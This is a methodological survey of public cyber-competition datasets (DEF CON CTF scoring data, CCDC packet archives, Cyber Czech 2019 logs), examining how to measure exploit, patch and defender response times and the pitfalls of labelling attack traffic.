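| wdub | HITCON, round 54 | 20 of 20 | 92 | 63 |
| imap | HITCON, round 93 | 13 of 20 | 177 | 130 |
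| justify | PPP, round 155 | 16 of 20 | 218 | 219 |

A survival curve plots the share of teams that have not yet succeeded. For imap, it starts at 100% and drops to 95% in round 93, when HITCON breaks in. It stands at 70% after round 113 and 55% after round 119, then reaches 50% in round 130, which is therefore the median. It ends at 35% because seven teams never got in. Assigning those seven any value after round 130 gives the same median, but the choice of value changes the mean. If the contest had run for another 100 rounds without any new success, the same method would have raised the mean for imap from 177 to 212, although no team had become any slower.

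In this contest, an average of 177 rounds passed before a team had a working exploit. This average can't be used to estimate how long it takes to develop one, because that time is unknown for a third of the teams.

According to Legitimate Business Syndicate's *Final Scores* (2014), PPP had a working exploit for badger before the end of the second day, but a bug in the organizers' software prevented PPP from scoring with it. Yam's table gives PPP 273 for badger, the same value as for teams that had no exploit. Routards was the only team to score on badger, in round 272, the last of the game.

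### When the clock started

The thesis counts rounds from the start of the event, but the organizers released some services later. Stratum 0's *DEF CON 22 Capture The Flag* (2014), a player's account, reports that justify came out on the second day and that PPP had a working exploit after about half an hour. PPP first scored on justify in round 155, and half an hour is six rounds, so the release was probably around round 149. The thesis therefore lists PPP's time for this service as nearly 13 hours of play, although it was about 30 minutes from release.

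The same correction lowers the median for justify from 219 rounds to about 70, or just under six hours of play. The release times for eliza, wdub and imap are unknown, so their figures in the table are upper limits on the time from release. Comparisons between teams on one service and the correlations with rank are still valid, since every team had the same starting point. The table can't be used to compare services, because they were released at different times. Justify looks far harder than eliza in the table, but much of the difference is due to its later release.

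Round counts can also understate the time teams spent working overnight, because the counter stopped when play did but players could keep working. Yam places rounds 91 and 92 near the end of the first day. HITCON first scored on imap in round 93, the next team in round 110, and seven more between rounds 113 and 119. If the night fell between rounds 93 and 110, those 17 rounds represent 85 minutes of play and perhaps half a day of work.

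The patch data suggest that the second morning began around round 111. PPP and More Smoked Leet Chicken lost their last imap flags in that round, and Dragon Sector and blue-lotus lost theirs in round 112. Several other teams began to attack at the same time, so it looks very much as if teams were installing what they had prepared overnight. The database includes the start and end time of each round, so an analyst could check this and convert rounds into hours.

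### Eight teams in round 63

HITCON scored its first wdub flag in round 54 and PPP in round 60. Eight more teams scored their first in round 63, all using the same variant as HITCON and PPP, and five others followed by round 70. Either the eight teams found and exploited the same flaw independently and finished within the same five minutes, or their attacks were connected in some way.

The obvious possible explanation is that teams copied each other's exploits. The organizers gave every team recordings of its own traffic, and Stratum 0 describes its players searching these recordings for exploits and replaying the ones they found. In *DEF CON 21~23 CTF*, MaskRay recalls helping to build a full-text search engine for blue-lotus's captures. In the slides *Defcon22 Final Traffic Analysis*, HITCON player Jeffxx names wdub and imap as services where teams quickly found and reused each other's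 exploits.

The wdub exploit was also easy to copy. It was a directory traversal, a request that makes a web server return a file from outside its public folder. A team that stole the exploit could resend the request to another team with almost no changes.

The slides show that a new capture file appeared every 15 minutes. An attack that HITCON made in round 54 should have reached its victims' feeds by about round 57, leaving them half an hour to find and resend the request. PPP's attacks in round 60 would have arrived at about round 63, leaving time only for automatic replay. The timing therefore also makes HITCON the likelier source, provided that it had attacked these eight teams by then.

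Two other explanations are hard to rule out. Directory traversal is among the first things an experienced player tries on a web server, and the requests are so short that two people who discover the flaw separately will write nearly the same one. The matching variants are therefore weak evidence on their own. The database also records when teams submitted flags, so a fault in the submission system that cleared up in round 63 would make thefts from several rounds appear to begin together. One of the eight, HackingForChiMac, scored its first eliza flag in that round, so it may have replayed two captured exploits at once or only just got its submissions working. The organizers' big-screen display of attacks, which at least one team assigned a player to watch, can't be the cause, because it first ran on Saturday and round 63 was on Friday.

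Copying is still the best explanation for most of the eight. The captures could settle this, because they should show whether each team received a matching request before it first sent one. Yam left tracing individual exploits from team to team for future work.

If the eight did copy, their times measure how fast a team can search a traffic feed. To estimate how long it takes to discover the flaw, a researcher should treat the other teams as censored from the moment the exploit reached their feeds. For wdub, HITCON's is then the only certain discovery time, and PPP's is a possible second. The median discovery time is therefore unknown, although all 20 teams eventually scored.

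First successes on eliza, by contrast, are spread over more than 100 rounds, with no cluster like the one in round 63. Jeffxx also lists the eliza exploits of HITCON and "korea" among those that were hard to replay. The successes look much more like the work of separate teams, although 15 of the 19 exploits belong to one variant. Yam concludes that this variant was probably PPP's and that the other teams captured it. The timing table in Yam's thesis contradicts this, because four teams had scored with the variant before PPP did. The earliest was Raon_ASRT, in round 36, which agrees with the slides.

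Comparing exploits can also miss copies. Stratum 0 says its team, StratumAuhuur, took more than an hour and a half to replicate PPP's attack on justify, but in the thesis the two teams' justify exploits are different variants. Jeffxx names PPP's justify exploit as another that was hard to replay, so StratumAuhuur may have had to rewrite it so heavily that it no longer resembled the original. When an exploit is simple to copy, the comparison can't show whether anyone copied it, because the bytes are identical either way.

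### What counts as patched

Yam considered a service patched from the first round after which it lost no more flags. A program can calculate this from the database alone, but the resulting patch time depends as much on the attackers as on the defender.

A team that fixed a flaw in round 120 and lost one flag through a different flaw in round 260 has a patch time of 261. This must have happened often, since Jeffxx reports that many teams' patches left holes open. After teams repaired imap, Dragon Sector found that some copies still wrote one byte too far, and it developed a second exploit for them. Other teams put a filter in front of a service to block suspicious words, and PPP got past it by encoding the words differently.

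PPP also used its justify exploit to create a link to wdub's flag on the victim's machine, and then fetched the link through wdub. A team could therefore lose wdub flags because it had failed to protect justify. According to Stratum 0, the organizers also added a scripting language to wdub during the contest, which may have introduced flaws that no earlier patch could have covered. By Yam's definition, 18 of the 20 teams never patched wdub. They include PPP and HITCON, which were the first two teams to exploit it and so must have known about at least one of its flaws.

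Backdoors have a similar effect. A script like Raon_ASRT's keeps sending flags after the owner has patched the program, so the service still appears vulnerable in the database.

An unrepaired program can also look patched if attackers stop trying, perhaps because the service has no points left. Six services never lost a flag. Because these services were up only part of the time, Yam could not tell whether their owners had repaired them, and gave them the value 273. Three of the six belonged to Binja, which lost 16 flags in the whole contest, fewer than any other team. Its average patch time is nevertheless the third slowest, at 269.5.

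Of the 80 patch times, 37 are 273 and therefore censored, compared with 12 of the 80 exploit times on the same services. Many of the remaining patch times include the hours before a service was released.

A better measure would follow one exploit against one team, from the first theft to the first round in which the exploit stops working. Starting from the first theft would make it a measure of the response to an attack. Yam proposes something similar for later research. For imap, for example, the earliest theft from any team was in round 93 and PPP lost its last flag in round 111, so PPP needed at most 18 rounds to stop its losses, perhaps with a night in between. HITCON was the first team to exploit the flaw but kept losing imap flags until round 158.

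### What the winners had in common

Yam calculated the correlation of each measure with final rank, where 1 is the best rank. Teams with a low average exploit time tended to finish near the top (0.72), as did those with a low average patch time (0.72), many stolen flags (−0.73) or high uptime (−0.71). The number of flags a team lost correlated less strongly with rank (0.36), and the attack rate had almost no correlation (0.17).

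Lost flags correlate only weakly with rank, but this does not support the thesis's conclusion that a purely offensive strategy may have worked better than a balanced one. Patch time correlates with rank as strongly as exploit time does, and the weak correlation for lost flags reflects the scoring rules. A victim lost 19 points in a round whether one team or ten captured its flag, but the count of lost flags was ten times higher in the second case. After a service ran out of points, the count kept rising although its owner lost no more points.

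The sample is also small. With 20 teams, a correlation of 0.72 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.9, and a correlation of 0.36 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.7. Yam cautions that data from a single contest can only suggest what contributes to success.

Some of the differences have little to do with technical skill. Stratum 0 admits that nobody on its team realized during the entire first day that an internal page showed which of its services were down, although the instructions mentioned it. The team was 18th of 20 that evening and finished the competition eighth.

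### Who attacked whom in 2013

Copying also dominates the other main study of DEF CON traffic, *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises*, which used the 2013 finals to test whether software can identify the team behind an attack. Each of its roughly 10 million records describes one stream of data by its time, the service, how often each byte value and ARM processor instruction appears, and a hash of the whole content.

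The researchers sorted the attacks on each team by time, trained four methods on the earliest 90% and tested them on the last 10%. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It identified the right attacker in 37% of cases on average, ranging from 22% to 50% across victim teams. Guessing at random among 19 attackers would be right about 5% of the time.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some teams attack far more than others. By Yam's counts, always naming BalalaikaCr3w as the attacker would have been right for 16% of successful attacks in 2014. The study does not report how accurate such a rule would have been on the 2013 data.

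Most of the errors involved payloads that several teams had used against the same victim. The study calls these attacks deceptive. They made up just under 35% of the distinct attacks, but almost 90% of all attacks were repeat uses of a payload by teams that had not been the first to use it. When several teams send identical bytes, the classifier can use only the time, the service and each team's habits to identify the sender.

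The researchers also removed some of the copies from the training data. Keeping only the three most frequent users of each payload raised average accuracy to 42%, but it helped for only 11 of the 20 victims, and they chose three because it performed best. Keeping only the first team to use each payload lowered accuracy to 34%.

"Deception" is a misleading word here, because a team that replays an exploit wants the flag, and there is no sign that it wants the exploit's creator to be blamed. Some of the shared payloads may not have been exploits. The study describes no step that separates successful thefts from failed attempts, probes or ordinary requests, and two teams that sent the same harmless greeting to a service would also produce matching hashes. The 2014 figures suggest that thefts were a small minority, since Yam found only about half a million successful attacks in a contest of the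 same size.

Deception did occur a year later, when, according to Jeffxx, PPP had built a framework for launching attacks from weaker teams' machines. The source address of such an attack belongs to an innocent team, so a label based on it is wrong. Researchers can check the label against the scoring database, which shows who submitted the flag.

### Later releases and stealth ports

Legitimate Business Syndicate made its scoring data public from its first year. Its *2013 Visual Branding* (2013) invited readers to download and audit the 2013 database. Roptimus (2014) did so and confirmed that PPP had won convincingly, but found that "beyond that things get pretty foggy pretty quickly". Legitimate Business Syndicate's *2014 Finals Scorebot SQL Dump* (2015) provided the 2014 database, with instructions for loading and querying it.

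The 2017 release is the most promising for studying patches. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *DEF CON CTF 2017 Final Scores and Data Dumps* (2017) includes the program files, each with the team and service in its filename. A researcher could compare a team's versions of a service to see what the team changed, rather than inferring a patch from the absence of thefts. Exploit times from 2017 are hard to compare with those from other years because the programs ran on cLEMENCy, a processor design that the organizers invented for the event, and the players' usual tools did not work on them.

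Order of the Overflow took over as organizer in 2018 and for two years delayed giving teams the recordings of their own traffic. Under the rules in Order of the Overflow (2019), teams received the traffic for a service only after several of them had exploited it heavily or play on it had settled down. Order of the Overflow (2020) explains that the older system had come to favor tools that replayed exploits over people who analyzed traffic. The delay helps research on attacker timing because, until the organizers released the traffic for a service, a team's first exploit was much more likely to be its own work than in 2014. The 2019 release included a file of all recorded exploitation events.

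The 2020 finals introduced stealth ports, which hid an attack from its victim but halved the points it earned. Victims could now read all other traffic immediately. In the first half of the contest, almost all the attacks the organizers saw used stealth ports. Later, teams seemed to decide whether to use them based on whether the victim was ahead of them, how soon the service would close and how well the victim could analyze traffic.

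Order of the Overflow published a list of all stealthy and open attacks from that year, which might allow a direct test of copying. If rivals' first successes cluster after open attacks but not after stealthy ones, the rivals were probably finding the exploits in their packet captures. The test would be imperfect because teams did not choose between stealthy and open attacks at random and may have hidden the exploits that were easiest to copy.

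The organizers also noticed that stealthy attacks made defense harder. Some flaws are hard to find but easy to exploit, and teams normally learn of them by seeing the attack in their own traffic. When attacks were stealthy, teams had to find such flaws by studying the program, which they found extremely difficult. Patch times from 2020 and 2021 therefore depend on which port the attackers used. However, the organizers tested and installed every patch themselves, so their records should contain the actual patch times, which Yam had to infer.

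Exploit times from 2020 are also harder to analyze because a service closed as soon as any one team had stolen 600 flags from it. With 15 rivals to steal from, a team could reach that number in 40 rounds, and the exploit times of teams that had not yet broken in were then censored. Services that one team dominated have the shortest records, so pooling exploit times across services without allowing for this would bias the results. In 2021, according to Order of the Overflow (2021), most services had flag limits fixed in advance.

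Some of these files have moved. Order of the Overflow posted the same notice on its pages for 2019, 2020 and 2021, saying that heavy downloading had made its storage bills "unreal" and that it now hosted fewer files. The group refers readers to DEF CON's media server, which holds the full set for 2020. For 2021, it directs them to a folder named after the qualifying round, which it says "should" also contain the packet captures.

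## The packet archives of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition

Yam could find thefts in the DEF CON traffic because the organizers had published data on every stolen flag. The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC) has released far more traffic, but no such data. The recording of its 2016 national final is almost 2 TB, seven times the size of the 2014 DEF CON captures. It comes with only a short description of the network, so researchers have to work out for themselves which packets belonged to attacks.

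CCDC recordings come from the national finals and from two regional contests, the Mid-Atlantic and the Western.

### The national finals

The University of Texas at San Antonio holds the national final each April, after qualifying and regional rounds. According to the university's *Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition Effort* (2018), the organizers can publish the traffic with addresses and contents intact because they warn participants that they release it.

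LANDER, a network-data project at the University of Southern California, hosts the recordings and publishes a description of each. The recordings range in size from 392 GB for *NCCDC logs-20110408* to 1.99 TB for *NCCDC logs-20160422* (2016).

| Final | Size as distributed | Teams | Fictional organization | Documented addresses besides the teams' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 392 GB | 9 | – | Red team's subnets |
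| 2012 | 404 GB | 10 | Web-hosting company | Internet proxy |
| 2013 | 687 GB | 10 | Prison | Internet proxy |
| 2015 | 1.08 TB | 10 | Electrical utility | Organizers' monitoring machines |
| 2016 | 1.99 TB | 10 | Defense contractor | Internet proxy |
| 2017 | 803 GB | 10 | Comic-book retailer | Internet proxy; some scoring subnets |

The San Antonio organizers also list a recording of the 2014 final, which they set in a company hosting online games.

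Anyone who wants the files from LANDER must submit a request for review and accept a data-use agreement, which allows commercial use. The organizers describe the recordings as freely available to any researcher or student through IMPACT, a data exchange backed by the US government. However, *A Survey of Network-based Intrusion Detection Data Sets* (Ring, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2019) reports that IMPACT gave accounts only to researchers from eight approved countries. Ring and colleagues could not assess the data because they work in Germany, which was not on the list.

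According to the University of Texas at San Antonio, these recordings accounted for almost half of all downloads from IMPACT in 2016. Published results based on them are much harder to find. LANDER's description of each recording has a heading for results obtained with it, and the entry in every description is "No results yet."

The recordings and the federal grant that supported the competition both ended in 2017. LANDER's *NCCDC logs zeek-20170413* describes the latest release, a set of logs of the 2017 packets from November 2019. Benjamin Bornholm, a master's student at the Rochester Institute of Technology, made them with Zeek, a program that turns packets into records of connections, web requests and other activity. The logs take up 42 GB and come with the files that Zeek found in the traffic, including 73,647 from the first day.

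To preserve the packets' timestamps, Bornholm replayed them in real time to a dummy network interface on which Zeek was listening. A program listening this way normally records when each packet arrives, so the logs may have the right intervals but dates from 2019. Before matching the logs to anything else, an analyst should compare the times that the logs and the packets give for one connection.

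### Ten defenses against the same attackers

The national recordings are attractive mainly because several teams defend copies of the same network at once. In 2016, ten teams each defended eight servers, five workstations and two remote networks, with the same software for every team, and one professional red team attacked them all. A researcher could compare how the same attackers fared against ten defenses. West Point's recordings hardly allow this because they mostly cover a single team.

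The comparison would not be entirely fair. *Red Teaming at NCCDC 2018* (2018), an attacker's account of the final held two years later, describes charts that showed the red team which students were doing well and "could use some extra attention". If earlier red teams worked the same way, the best defenders faced the most attacks, and a count of break-ins would underestimate their skill.

The charts were part of Traphouse, a shared tool that also kept each attacker's points and progress from one contest to the next. Its records would be roughly equivalent to the NSA's list of compromises, but LANDER's releases contain only network traffic and logs made from that traffic.

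### What the central switch recorded

Each group at the final, including the red team and every student team, had its own connection to a central switch, where the organizers recorded the traffic. LANDER's *NCCDC logs-20120420* (2012) states that this recording missed all communication within a group. It can therefore show an attacker entering a team's network, but usually not moving between machines inside it. Host logs would fill some of this gap, but the releases include none.

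The switch also carried a great deal of traffic from the contest itself. In 2012 and 2013 a scoring program tested the teams' services every three to five minutes. For each check it either picked a new source address from a large pool or reused an old one. Each team had to keep six mail, web and DNS services running, so ten teams would have received about 900 checks an hour in total. An analyst who doesn't know the pool could easily mistake these checks for visits from many unrelated users.

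Some addresses don't show which machine was involved. According to LANDER's *NCCDC logs-20150424* (2015), each team's simulated control center and power plant in the 2015 contest were behind a firewall that translated addresses, so an address recorded at the central switch may not be the one the machine used inside. Each team's main network also contained a "canary", a machine that the organizers used for monitoring and the students did not control, so labelling traffic by subnet would attribute the canary's traffic to the students. In several years the teams' web traffic went through a proxy, so the packets' destination address was the proxy's rather than the website's.

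### The regional recordings

Netresec, a network-forensics company, hosts captures from the Mid-Atlantic contest that anyone can download. The 2012 contest is the best documented because *"Capture the Flag" Data Capture Experiences* (Jones and Conrad, 2012) describes how it was recorded. Jones and Conrad, who worked for CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, captured about 16 GB at the event's central switch. Their recording contains all the traffic between the red team and the student teams, who were defending a fictional medical network. When the paper was written, they were still looking for a way to share the recording, and it is unclear whether Netresec's files for that year are the same one.

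Jones and Conrad list what they would have liked to know before an event, including network maps, address plans, firewall settings, the hours of play and which other logs would exist. Researchers who download a capture years later need the same information but are much less likely to get it.

According to Trisul, a maker of network-monitoring software, the Western contest publicly released about 1 TB from its March 2018 event, in files of 477 MB each. The contest continues, but has become harder to record from one place. *WRCCDC Regionals Writeup* (moonpiedumplings, 2025), a competitor's account, describes a network of one cloud environment and two physical ones, with one of the three partly cut off from the rest. A sensor on a central switch would probably miss much of what happened there. Jones and Conrad recorded 375 GB at a security conference in 2011 and 169 GB in 2012, but missed most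 of the traffic from its capture-the-flag contest because the contest ran in the cloud.

### Labelling by address and by schedule

If the attackers' addresses are known, an analyst can label the traffic by address. The 2011 national final is the best candidate because LANDER lists 25 subnets from which the red team could choose its addresses. The analyst would convert the packets into flows and label every flow between one of these subnets and a defending team's network as red-team traffic. This should include connections opened by the defending team's machines, because a compromised computer often connects back to the attacker. Like the team labels at DEF CON, these labels would identify who was communicating but would not distinguish a scan from a theft.

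The 2011 list of subnets gives one address for each, such as 10.160.0.1, but not the subnet's size, so analysts have to guess which other addresses belong to it. The list is also unsafe to use for other years. LANDER's *NCCDC logs-20170413* names three subnets connected with scoring, including 10.160.169.0 and 10.160.201.0. If the red team's range in 2011 covered every address beginning with 10.160, an analyst who applied the old list to the 2017 recording would label uptime checks as attacks.

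For the other years, an analyst can narrow down the attack traffic by excluding the proxy, the known scoring addresses and the organizers' monitoring machines. The remaining traffic still mixes the attackers with simulated users, organizers and any unlisted scoring addresses. Scoring checks might be recognizable because the same request should reach all ten teams within a short time. But red teams also automate their attacks, and a script that tries one exploit on every team produces much the same pattern.

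Labelling by schedule treats all traffic to a target during a known attack as hostile. This can work on a test network, where researchers schedule the attacks themselves. At a CCDC event, the attackers, users and scoring program are all active at the same time for hours, so a timetable could at most identify periods with no attacks, such as the time before the red team was allowed to begin.

LANDER's descriptions do not give such a timetable, and their dates need checking. The description of *NCCDC logs-20130419* (2013) gives 18–20 April for the competition but 19–21 April for the recording. Jones and Conrad advise anyone recording a contest to start before it goes live and to take notes throughout. Doing both would make labelling much easier, because the early traffic would provide a sample without red-team attacks and the notes would supply the times.

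### Labels from an intrusion detection system

The easiest way to label a large capture is to run an IDS over it and count whatever raises an alert as an attack. Trisul did the first step with eight files from the Western recording, which cover roughly 13 minutes. It ran Suricata over them with every rule from a large free collection. According to *Analyzing the WRCCDC PCAPs*, the alerts included a great many for port scans and a few for EternalBlue, a well-known exploit for Windows file sharing.

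Trisul sensibly used the IDS alerts as starting points, but researchers run into problems when they treat the alerts as ground truth. *Red Teaming at NCCDC 2018* mentions that some attackers brought powerful hidden control programs they had written themselves. Researchers would most want to study the traffic from these programs, but an IDS would probably have no pattern for it.

If the researcher then uses the labels to score an IDS, the test is circular. Suppose a capture contains 100 real attacks. Detector A raises 100 alerts, 60 for real attacks and 40 for harmless uptime checks, and the researcher uses these alerts as labels. Detector B catches 90 of the real attacks, including 55 of the 60 that A caught, and raises no false alarms.

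| | Share of attacks caught, true | Share caught, by A's labels | Share of alarms correct, true | Share correct, by A's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 60% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Detector B | 90% | 55% | 100% | 61% |

Scored against these labels, A is perfect and B does poorly, because B loses credit for ignoring the uptime checks and the 35 attacks that only B found count as false alarms. The score of a machine-learning detector trained on A's alerts likewise measures how closely it imitates A. Using a different IDS to label the test data helps only partly, since two products may share many rules and so make the same mistakes.

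Ring and colleagues classify datasets labelled by an IDS separately and warn that some of the labels may be wrong. A researcher could estimate the error rate by inspecting a random sample of the traffic by hand, but this works much better for false alarms than for missed attacks. If one in 10,000 flows without alerts is a missed attack, a random sample of 1,000 of those flows has about a 90% chance of containing none. Labels based on documented red-team actions, such as those for the Locked Shields exercise, don't depend on what an IDS detected.

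### The shortage of normal traffic

Even with accurate labels, a researcher would still need harmless traffic to count false alarms. Ring and colleagues judge that the DEF CON and Mid-Atlantic recordings are almost entirely attack traffic, with little normal user behavior. Jones and Conrad, who had recorded one of these events, compare the analyst's task to finding "the needle in the needle stack". They add that such traffic lacks the unexplained noise of a real network, where much of what arrives is neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

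This judgment probably doesn't extend to the other CCDC recordings, at least regarding volume. In Trisul's sample from the Western contest, 10 to 15 flows made up more than 30% of the traffic, and updates for Windows and Symantec software were prominent. The national recordings include traffic from generators and live users. These recordings may still lack the variety of traffic in a working office. A detector trained to treat update downloads and uptime checks as normal might raise false alarms when employees do something unusual.

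Ring and colleagues describe a remedy called salting, in which researchers merge attack traffic with normal traffic from another network. The CIC DoS dataset, for instance, combines eight kinds of denial-of-service attack with attack-free traffic from an older dataset. A researcher could do the same with a CCDC capture by changing its addresses and times to fit the second network. However, the two networks will also differ in easily overlooked ways, such as the TTL values that spoiled the DARPA data. A detector may then appear to recognize attacks very well when it has only learned to recognize the competition network. The merged datasets in the survey mostly took their attacks from botnet recordings and test networks, so there is little evidence of how well salting works with competition traffic.

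Others have used the traffic for purposes where its balance matters less. At the 2013 national final, engineers from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tried out Traffic Circle, a program that visualizes network traffic. The University of Texas at San Antonio reports that the volume and complexity of the traffic exposed several performance problems, which the engineers then addressed. Jones and Conrad also considered their recordings good for testing tools and for training. They thought valid scientific experiments were possible, but only with more rigorous recording and labelling.

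### A better map from Carnegie Mellon

Carnegie Mellon later released a smaller, better documented recording of a cyber exercise that its Software Engineering Institute held in June 2015. The release has 21 packet files and 2,442 hourly files of flow records, which run from 2 to 18 June. It also includes diagrams of the virtual network and a description of each sensor that identifies the switch on the diagrams where it recorded. An analyst can therefore tell which parts of the network each sensor covered and compare what different sensors recorded.

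Researchers can also search the flow records without the processing that a terabyte of packets requires. In the institute's example, just over half of the 21.2 million outbound records were for traffic to port 53, which computers use to look up machine names. The institute documents the network and sensors in detail but provides no list of attacks, so a researcher testing an IDS would still have to label the traffic.

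## Defender response in the Cyber Czech 2019 logs

Masaryk University in Brno held the Cyber Czech defense exercise with the Czech National Cyber and Information Security Agency on 19 and 20 March 2019. Unlike Carnegie Mellon, it published an attack schedule along with the network plan. The release also includes logs from the machines that five teams defended, whereas West Point's logs come from a single team. The dataset is probably the best public source for studying how quickly defenders react to an attack.

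### Five teams and one schedule

Tovarňák, Špaček and Vykopal (2020) report in *Traffic and log data captured during a cyber defense exercise* that the 20 participants came from Czech public administration and critical infrastructure. The participants formed five blue teams of four. Each team defended its own copy of a fictitious organization's network, and the red team had planted the same flaws in every copy. The red team consisted of security professionals from the agency and the university's incident response team. Others from the same two groups played employees, who did routine work on the network and could ask the blue teams for help.

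On the first day the teams explored their networks and could repair any flaws they found. The attacks came on the second day and lasted six hours without a break.

This design suits the study of defenders because the organizers tried to keep everything else the same. *Lessons Learned From Complex Hands-on Defence Exercises in a Cyber Range* (Vykopal, Vizvary and colleagues, 2017) describes the six runs of Cyber Czech between 2015 and 2017. The organizers used questionnaires completed beforehand to spread skills evenly across the teams. The red team left the networks alone while the teams explored them, then attacked in a fixed order so that each team faced an equal load. If one team stops an attack in ten minutes and another needs an hour, the difference therefore likely comes from the defenders.

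The 2019 red team had more freedom. Tovarňák and colleagues describe the published schedule as a plan that the attackers could depart from when a team's countermeasures got in their way. The organizers also encouraged them to be creative. Seker (2019), in *The Concept of Cyber Defence Exercises (CDX)*, calls this type of exercise a hybrid because the organizers write the scenario in advance but the red team attacks live. An analyst can therefore use the schedule to decide when to look for an attack, but not to confirm that it took place.

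### What the organizers recorded

The recording runs from 11:00 to 18:00 on the first day and from 8:00 to 15:30 on the second. It contains 469,113 network flows, 6,083,409 Linux log entries and 2,901,154 Windows events. The release page, *Traffic and Log Data Captured During a Cyber Defense Exercise* (2020), provides the data as 274.5 MB of compressed files. The flows include some details of web, email and other traffic, but the release has no packet captures. A local time server synchronized all the machines' clocks, so the timestamps don't need repair, unlike those in West Point's 2009 logs.

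The organizers captured traffic at a gateway between the teams' networks and a simulated Internet, which held the attackers and the public services. The captures include all traffic entering or leaving a team's network but none of the traffic inside it, as with those from the central switch at the CCDC finals.

Host logs fill part of this gap. The Linux logs include remote logins, new or changed user accounts and messages from the machines' own firewalls, while the Windows logs include logins and uses of higher privileges. But the release has no logs from the Cisco firewalls at the edge of each team's network, a serious omission because blocking an attacker's address there is one of the most obvious responses. An analyst would have to infer a block from the flows. The gateway was outside the firewalls, so blocked requests should still appear there, but without replies.

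Host logs can also go missing. The rules forbade participants to change the logging settings, but a team that broke this rule could stop a machine's logs until the support staff noticed. *Hybrid IoT Cyber Range* describes the same problem in exercises generally, where participants reconfigure a machine and it stops sending its logs. A gap in a machine's logs is therefore not evidence that the team was inactive.

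Tovarňák and colleagues describe five teams but six identical team networks, and later researchers have treated all six as belonging to teams. One network has far less traffic than the rest. Dusil, Husák and Sadlek (2025), in *Fast and Configurable Detection of Device Dependencies in Network Traffic*, count 30,781 flows for it and between 63,400 and 116,897 for each of the others. It may well have had no defenders. If so, counting it as a team would add one that never responds to anything. It could still serve as a control, because defenders could not have caused any service restarts there.

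### Timing the response to one attack

The schedule lists 16 attacks, with the type, importance, target part of the network, and planned start and end of each. The example below follows the web attack planned for 1:00 to 2:00 in exercise time. This attack is a good example because it had to cross the gateway to reach its targets, the servers that each team had to keep open to the outside, and because no other attack was planned during its first half hour. The schedule and addresses in the example are real, but all clock times and team actions are invented.

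The schedule lists times relative to the start of the exercise, but not the time of day it began. The first planned attack is a network scan, and the red team should have been inactive before it, so the first scans from the attackers' addresses on the second morning should mark the start. If those scans appear at 9:00, the web attack is due at 10:00.

The analyst next confirms the attack in the flows. The release lists the 28 address ranges reserved for the red team, which hold about 600,000 addresses. An attacker could switch to a new address whenever a team blocked the old one. For Team 3, the analyst selects the web requests sent from these ranges to the team's public servers, whose addresses begin with 9.66.33, and looks for the first exploit attempt. Suppose it arrived at 10:06. Each team needs its own starting time, since the attackers may have worked through the teams one after another.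 The attackers also had addresses in the same range as the exercise's legitimate mail and web services, so the analyst needs the network plan to tell attackers from services.

The analyst then reads the logs of the attacked server. These use addresses from a separate maintenance network, which the network plan matches to the other set. Starting at 10:06, the analyst looks for the first action that could have hindered the attack, such as a new firewall rule, a disabled account or a restarted service. Team 3's logs might show an administrator logging in at 10:31 and restarting the web server at 10:34. If the same malicious request fails from then on, the restart was very probably a response to the attack, and the response time is 28 minutes.

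Repeating this for every team might give the following results.

| Team | First attack request | First relevant action | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 | 10:19, new rule in the server's own firewall | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 10:04 | 10:52, account disabled | 48 minutes |
| 3 | 10:06 | 10:34, web server restarted | 28 minutes |
| 4 | 10:09 | None by 11:00 | More than 51 minutes |
| 5 | 10:11 | Flaw repaired on the first day | Not applicable |

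Team 4's time is censored because a second wave of web attacks on the same servers was scheduled to start at 11:00 (2:00 in exercise time), and anything the team did after that could be a response to the second wave. The median for Teams 1 to 4 lies between 28 and 48 minutes regardless of how long Team 4 took.

Team 5 has no response time because it had already fixed the flaw before the attack. Recording its time as zero would confuse prevention with a fast reaction, but if the team is left out, the remaining figures describe only the less prepared teams. A fair report would give the number of teams that had already fixed the flaw alongside the median response time for the others. The first day's logs may show which teams had done so.

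The Cyber Czech response times are measured from an attack on the responding team, unlike the patch times from the 2014 DEF CON finals. Their starting point is also more precise than an entry in West Point's list of compromises.

### When the first action is not a response

Administrators restart services and change settings for many reasons besides attacks. If a team restarts something three times an hour at random moments, a restart will follow any attack after 20 minutes on average, even if the team noticed nothing. The schedule has no attacks between 4:00 and 4:30, so that period can be used for comparison. If a team was as active then as it was after attacks, its response times are little evidence that it noticed them. However, half an hour is a short sample, and some teams may have spent it repairing earlier damage.

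Overlapping attacks cause a similar problem. Only three of the 16 attacks are alone in their time slot: the opening scan, the first denial-of-service attack and one act of sabotage in the sixth hour. Two data thefts and two attempts to sabotage a critical application are planned between 3:00 and 4:00, so disabling an account at 3:40 could be a response to any of them.

Support staff or an attacker, rather than a defender, may have taken the action. Support staff could log in to any machine through the maintenance network and repair faults in the infrastructure. An attacker with administrator rights can also stop a service or disable an account as sabotage. The address from which the person logged in should often show which group they belonged to.

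Half of the planned attacks were aimed at least partly at machines inside the teams' networks. The flows for these attacks may show little more than the attacker's remote-control connection, which could have been open for an hour before the sabotage began. An analyst would have to take the sabotage's start time from the host logs, which depend on the machine under attack.

Even a correct response time includes the time the defenders spent finding a fix as well as the time they took to notice the attack. Each team sat around one table, and nobody recorded what its members said. Team 3 could have spotted the attack at 10:07 and spent 27 minutes finding a fix that would not break the website. Another team might have noticed the attack and decided it wasn't worth responding to, which would look the same in the logs as never noticing it. Email may help a little. It was the only channel the rules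 allowed between the blue teams, the attackers and the simulated users, so the mail servers' logs may show when a team wrote to somebody outside, though they are less likely to show why.

Finally, the sample is small. Five teams and 16 attacks give at most 80 response times, and each team's times are not independent, because the same four people were responsible for all of them. Only large, consistent differences between teams would mean much.

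### Studies of the dataset and of similar exercises

Researchers have so far used the Cyber Czech data mainly for other purposes. In *GRANEF*, Cermak and Sramkova (2021) tested a tool for investigating network traffic on a packet capture from the second day. The tool took about seven minutes to process the capture, which was about 6 GB and held 330,564 connections, and then typically answered queries within a second or two. It displays machines and connections as a web of links, which helps an analyst find suspicious traffic but largely ignores the order of events. Cermak and Sramkova list the handling of time among the tool's unsolved problems, so it would be of limited use for measuring defenders' responses.

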